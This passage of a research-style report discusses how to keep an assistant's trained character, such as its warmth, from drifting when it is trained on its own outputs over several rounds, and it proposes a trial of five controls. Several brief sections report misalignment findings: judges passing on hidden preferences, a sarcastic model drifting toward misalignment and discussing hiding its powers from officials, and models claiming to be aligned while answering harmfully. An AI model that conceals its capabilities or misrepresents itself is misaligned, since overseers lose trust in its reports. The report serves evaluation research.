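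Doan and colleagues measured some loss of content in styled replies, which matched the default answer's content less often than a second default answer did. Their result doesn't show how much content a careful rewrite of a warm answer would lose.

Gisler and colleagues' dolphin and eagle experiments also provide direct evidence that a rewriting model passes on its own preferences. It is safe to infer that it would pass on verbal tics as well, because they appear openly in the text the student trains on. If one model rewrites the entire dataset, the phrases it uses most could become very common and displace many smaller habits. Rewriting only the answers outside the accepted range limits this.

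A judge model may have the same tic it is supposed to catch, and so fail to flag it. In Open Character Training, GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge of which traits the students showed. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend adding human raters and a second judge.

The evidence for this risk comes from reinforcement learning, not from filtering. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student learned only from its own answers and a judge's scores, yet it acquired the judge's hidden preference. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge was a different model with the same preference. A judge that filters answers also influences the student without writing any text, because it decides which answers are kept, so a hidden preference could plausibly spread the same way.

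Using a judge from another model family should reduce that risk, but it won't reveal habits that most models share, such as overusing "flickered". People can check for those by rating a sample of answers from both sides of the cut-off without seeing the judge's scores. If they find the discarded answers no warmer than those kept just below the cut-off, the filter is removing data without controlling the trait.

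## Testing what the controls do to the character

A control can stop a trait from growing and still fail because the assistant loses its character. Suppose warmth starts at 60 and rises to 78 over five rounds without controls. Adding generic human text might hold warmth at 60 but produce an assistant that turns bland whenever a user challenges it. A phrase filter might keep the character intact but let warmth reach 77. Each control would pass a test of either growth or consistency and fail the other, so the developer has to judge both results together.

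### Asking a model to drop its character

Maiya and colleagues published several tests of character consistency that a developer can reuse. In one, each model answered 500 prompts held out from training. It then answered them again with each of eight instructions to drop the character, such as "Try VERY HARD to respond NEUTRALLY, without adopting any particular style."

The researchers trained a classifier, a small model that assigns each answer to one of the 11 personas, on answers written without those instructions. They then tested it on the other answers and reported F1, which combines the share of a persona's answers that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that persona that are right. A perfect score is 1. F1 falls when models return to a plain assistant style, because their answers then show few signs of the persona.

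Personas set only by a system prompt often broke. Activation steering, which shifts a model's activations towards a persona while it writes, held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Full character training had the highest average score and did better than DPO alone.

A high score on this test isn't always desirable. A request for a neutral tone is reasonable, and a good assistant would usually grant it. A developer could keep the instructions that challenge the assistant's identity and drop those that only ask for a plain style.

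The second-turn test avoids this problem. The original model, before character training, answers a prompt in its usual manner. The user then writes "Tell me more", and the trained model has to continue the conversation.

| Model | F1 after DPO alone | F1 after adding self-written data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Training on self-written data closed between 59% and 76% of the gap to a perfect score. A control that dilutes these data could therefore reduce that gain.

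It's hard to say how much the self-writing itself mattered, because Maiya and colleagues compared the self-written stage only with no second stage at all. The stage added about 8 million tokens of in-character text, and the same amount written by people might have worked just as well. The DPO examples were also single exchanges, while 2,000 of the self-written transcripts were ten-turn conversations, so practice at longer conversations could explain part of the improvement. To find out, a developer could replace a quarter, half or all of the self-written transcripts with human ones of the same length, then repeat the second-turn test.

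### Preferences and coherence

In the revealed-preference test, a model secretly adopts one of two traits and a judge guesses which. Each choice counts as a match between the two traits. Maiya and colleagues ran 25,000 matches per model and used the results to rate about 150 traits with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Each trait took part in roughly 330 matches.

Character training spread the scores much further apart. It also lowered the scores for traits opposed to a persona's constitution, although the constitutions describe only desired behaviour. The flourishing and loving personas both became less arrogant, but the flourishing persona put more weight on ethics, while the loving persona became gentler and more contemplative.

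This test can reveal changes in traits that nobody was tracking, but it can't replace a trait score because it records which trait a model chooses, not how strongly the answer shows it. An assistant that always chooses "supportive" would get the same result whether its warmth score was 60 or 90.

A judge compared pairs of answers to the same prompt for coherence. The researchers kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. Models trained with self-written data beat the DPO-only versions in 77% of comparisons for Llama, 75% for Qwen and 88% for Gemma. When training repeats in a loop, the developer should compare each new model with the starting model, because comparing it only with the previous round's model could miss a slow decline.

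Maiya and colleagues also ran five standard ability tests on three of the personas and report notable losses only for the misaligned one. But Qwen with the loving persona fell from 54.7 to 47.4 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and rose from 59.5 to about 70 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. A developer who measures a control against the original model could therefore mistake the effects of character training for effects of the control.

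### Why a classifier can reward exaggeration

A caricature is easier to recognise than a subtle character. In one example, steering made the sarcastic Llama answer a question about vaccines in capital letters, with a string of hyphenated words several lines long. The answer is barely readable, but a classifier that only has to name the persona would probably give it a top score because it is plainly sarcastic.

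Amplification can therefore raise F1. Suppose the classifier recognises a warm assistant 90% of the time at a warmth of 60 and 99% of the time at 85. A control that brings warmth back to 60 will appear to damage the character, even though it restored the level the developer wanted.

Verbal tics cause a similar problem. If only the loving persona opens with "Let's sit with that for a moment", the classifier may learn to rely on that phrase. Removing the phrase would then lower F1 without changing anything else about the character. The developer can test for this by deleting known tics from the classifier's training and test answers. The developer can also use a trait score with an upper limit and have a few people read answers without knowing which model wrote them, which should catch exaggeration that F1 misses.

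### Effects on other traits

Character training can also change traits that the constitution never mentions. *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous preprint under review, measured this in 11 versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, each trained on a different constitution. It scored every version against all 11 constitutions, using models that judged one another's answers to moral dilemmas without being told which model had written them.

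Training on a constitution raised the model's Elo score for that constitution by 156 points on average. But training on any constitution except "goodness" lowered the goodness score, even for the loving persona. The sarcastic model gained 140 points on misalignment, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned.

This result is a good reason to score traits that nobody intended to train, but it's weak evidence that sarcasm makes a model malicious. The main experiment used one small model and only moral dilemmas. In one published answer, the sarcastic model mocks the idea of hiding its growing powers from city officials, and a judge could mistake that irony for approval. The link also disappeared when the researchers put the sarcastic constitution in the original model's system prompt instead of training on it.

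It is also unclear which training stage caused the side effects. According to the main text, the researchers used the finished models that Maiya and colleagues released, but the appendix describes models taken from the end of DPO. In a separate test of the loving persona, much of the gain in the intended trait appeared early in DPO, and some intermediate versions scored higher than the final DPO model. Goodness fell during DPO. Stopping DPO earlier might therefore avoid some side effects without weakening the character much, and this would be easy to test.

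### A replication with 47 training runs

*Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, an undated post on a personal blog, reports an independent replication on Llama 3.1 8B with five new personas, including a curious scientist and an empathetic counsellor. The budget ran out after 47 of the 440 planned runs, which covered nine or ten random seeds per persona. The score for staying in character rose from 0.57 to 0.79, and the share of adversarial prompts that broke the character fell from 65% to 35%.

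The replication supports the general claim that this kind of training gives a model a character. It doesn't show what self-written data contribute, because the author trained on self-reflections, then added dialogues and finished with DPO, and reported no comparison without the self-reflections. The scoring may also have been lenient, since the untrained model passed the test of keeping the character without a system prompt 64% of the time.

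Authenticity scores fell by 0.06 and reasoning quality scores by 0.05. The author interprets the lower authenticity as slightly more "performed" behaviour, which one would expect from an exaggerated character. But the post doesn't give the variation between seeds for either score, so the declines could be noise.

Much remains untested. Maiya and colleagues trained only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The preprint on side effects calls for tests on frontier models and on models with no earlier training in helpfulness and honesty. Roe and colleagues want larger and more varied datasets. None of these studies compares the five controls on a persona over several rounds.

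### A trial of the five controls

A developer can make that comparison with seven versions of the loop. Each round trains on 1,000 examples, few enough for people to write some of them.

| Version | What happens in each round |
| --- | --- |
| Untreated | The newest model writes all the answers, and the developer discards earlier data |
| Human-written data | People write 250 of the answers in character |
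| Accumulation | The developer draws the 1,000 examples at random from all rounds so far |
| Varied prompts and personas | The prompts cover more topics and more kinds of user |
| Phrase removal | The developer caps overused phrases at the human rate |
| Style normalisation | A model from another family rewrites answers outside the chosen warmth range |
| All five | The developer applies all the changes together |

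With three random seeds and five rounds, this takes 7 × 3 × 5 = 105 training runs. For each seed, all seven versions should start from the same model and first dataset. They should also use the same number of examples and the same training settings, or a control might seem to work only because its model had less training.

The developer should run the untreated loop first, which takes 15 runs. If nothing grows in those runs, the controls in the other 90 would have nothing to counteract. Every version should also handle the weights the way the real pipeline does, either continuing from the last model or re-initialising. If the pipeline normally continues, re-initialising is worth testing as an eighth version, which brings the total to 120 runs.

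The training may be cheap. The replication estimated $8 to $10 per run but reported spending only about $50 on all 47. At those rates, 105 runs would cost between about $110 and $1,050, not including judging. But the trial also needs 1,250 human answers, which would take 625 hours to write at half an hour each. The developer can reuse these answers for all three seeds.

### What to measure

The target trait needs more test questions than the 12 that Roe and colleagues used. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small models on known mixtures of good and harmful medical advice, then measured how their behaviour changed. On two traits, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, 30 questions, each asked in six wordings, could detect shifts of about 3 to 11 percentage points. Most of the noise came from randomness in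 the models' answers, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge.

Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as the one that a test would catch 80% of the time:

smallest detectable change = 2.8 × s/√n

Here n is the number of questions, and s is the standard deviation across questions of the difference between two models' scores. If s is 12 points, 12 questions can detect a change of 9.7 points, and 60 can detect one of 4.3. Six wordings of one question don't count as six questions, because their answers tend to be correlated.

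Two of Kaplan's other precautions are easy to copy. Sampling every model twice shows how much scores vary when nothing has changed. Choosing questions on which the starting model scores near the middle leaves room for scores to move. One of Kaplan's reference models had little room to improve because 97% of its replies already had the top mark. The study covers harmful behaviour after a single round of training, so its exact figures may not apply to warmth.

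To catch unrelated tics, the developer should count every phrase in the answers, not just the ones it tried to remove. It should also score traits that the constitution doesn't mention, such as flattery and sarcasm, and report each score separately. In Kaplan's preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score didn't change even though two of the seven had clearly shifted.

Some test questions should come from outside the trained setting. If the training prompts are about personal problems, the test should include spreadsheets, code and long conversations. *C-Instrument* (2026) describes a model that learned to refuse fewer harmless requests. Its failures to refuse harmful requests barely changed on the evaluation used during development, but they increased on every independent test set.

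A model that reasons before answering needs testing with reasoning on and off. When three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, Kaplan's reasoning model showed almost no change in self-interest with reasoning on. With reasoning off, it gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often than a model trained only on good advice. If character works the same way, an assistant could seem stable in its default mode but become effusive when an operator turns off reasoning to save money.

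The developer shouldn't rely on what a model writes about itself to judge its character. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that some models trained on harmful examples produced harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. An assistant could likewise describe itself as calm in its biography but gush in its ordinary answers.

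Testing coherence requires a few simple counts as well as a judge, because Roe and colleagues saw sentences get shorter while coherence scores stayed fairly high. They tracked sentence length and the share of text characters that were emojis. They also measured perplexity on short pieces of text so that repetition wouldn't hide the damage.

### Illustrative acceptance rules

The developer should set the limits before seeing any results. For a character that starts at a warmth of 60, they might be:

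| Measure | Rule after five rounds |
| --- | --- |
| Untreated loop | Warmth rises by at least 15 points in two of the three seeds, or the trial can't judge the controls |
| Warmth | Between 55 and 65 in every seed |
| Verbal tics | No phrase both doubles its starting rate and appears in more than 2% of answers |
| Consistency | Second-turn F1 falls by no more than 0.03 |
| Coherence | A judge prefers the new answers to the starting model's in at least 45% of pairs |
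| Other traits and settings | No average over the three seeds moves by more than 5 points |

The warmth rule has a lower limit so that a control can't pass by making the assistant cold. A fall of 0.03 in F1 would erase 15% to 27% of the gain from self-written data in the second-turn test. A developer who cares more about consistency could allow a smaller fall.

If a control shifted warmth by 1 point per round, warmth would only reach 65 and would still pass, so the developer should test any control meant for longer use over more rounds.

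### Why single runs mislead

A trait that grows in one run can fail to grow at all when the same pipeline is trained again with a different seed, as happened in half of one set of sycophancy runs. If a trait grows in half of all untreated runs, a control that does nothing would seem to work half the time when tested with one seed, and would seem to work in all three runs one time in eight when tested with three.

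Testing several controls adds to the problem. If all six treated versions were useless and their results were independent, the chance that at least one stayed flat with all three seeds would be

1 − (7/8)⁶ = 55%

The developer should therefore repeat the winning version with new seeds. A useless control would pass all five of five more runs only about 3% of the time. The apparent benefit may shrink in the repeat, because the developer picked that version for its good result. In Kaplan's preliminary test, one behaviour fell by about 18 points, but it fell by 12 on a new set of questions.

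Three seeds also give little information about small effects. If the final change in warmth varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 6 points, a 90% confidence interval for the average change extends 10 points either side, or 3.4 points if the standard deviation is 2. Kaplan recommends reporting the smallest range around zero that contains this interval, which shows how much growth the test could have missed. A control whose range is wider than 5 points needs more seeds, even if its average change is zero.

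### Which control to try first

A developer who can't run the whole trial can start with the controls that take the fewest resources and are least likely to affect the character. Correcting a biased judge and re-initialising come before all five controls, because they address known causes of growth. Phrase removal comes next if the problem is a verbal tic. If warmth is growing, the developer can skip to accumulation. Human-written data come last because of the labour they require, although they have the strongest theoretical support.

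| Order | Control | What it acts on | Kind of evidence | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Removing repeated phrasing | Particular words and sentence patterns | Direct tests on overused phrases, but not over repeated rounds | Loses legitimate uses, and substitutes may appear |
| 2 | Accumulating data | The average of each training set | Borrowed from model collapse and political bias | Preserves early quirks and slows intended changes |
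| 3 | Varying prompts and personas | The situations in which the model writes | Direct measures of style after one round, and borrowed tests on gender stereotypes | More checking, and the assistant may copy its users |
| 4 | Normalising style | The manner of whole answers | Direct tests of filters for harmful traits, in one round | Can flatten the character or spread the rewriting model's habits |
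| 5 | Keeping human-written data | The level at which the loop settles | A proof for imitation training, and borrowed tests on toxicity, punctuation and social media posts | Writers' time, and a weaker character if they don't write in character |
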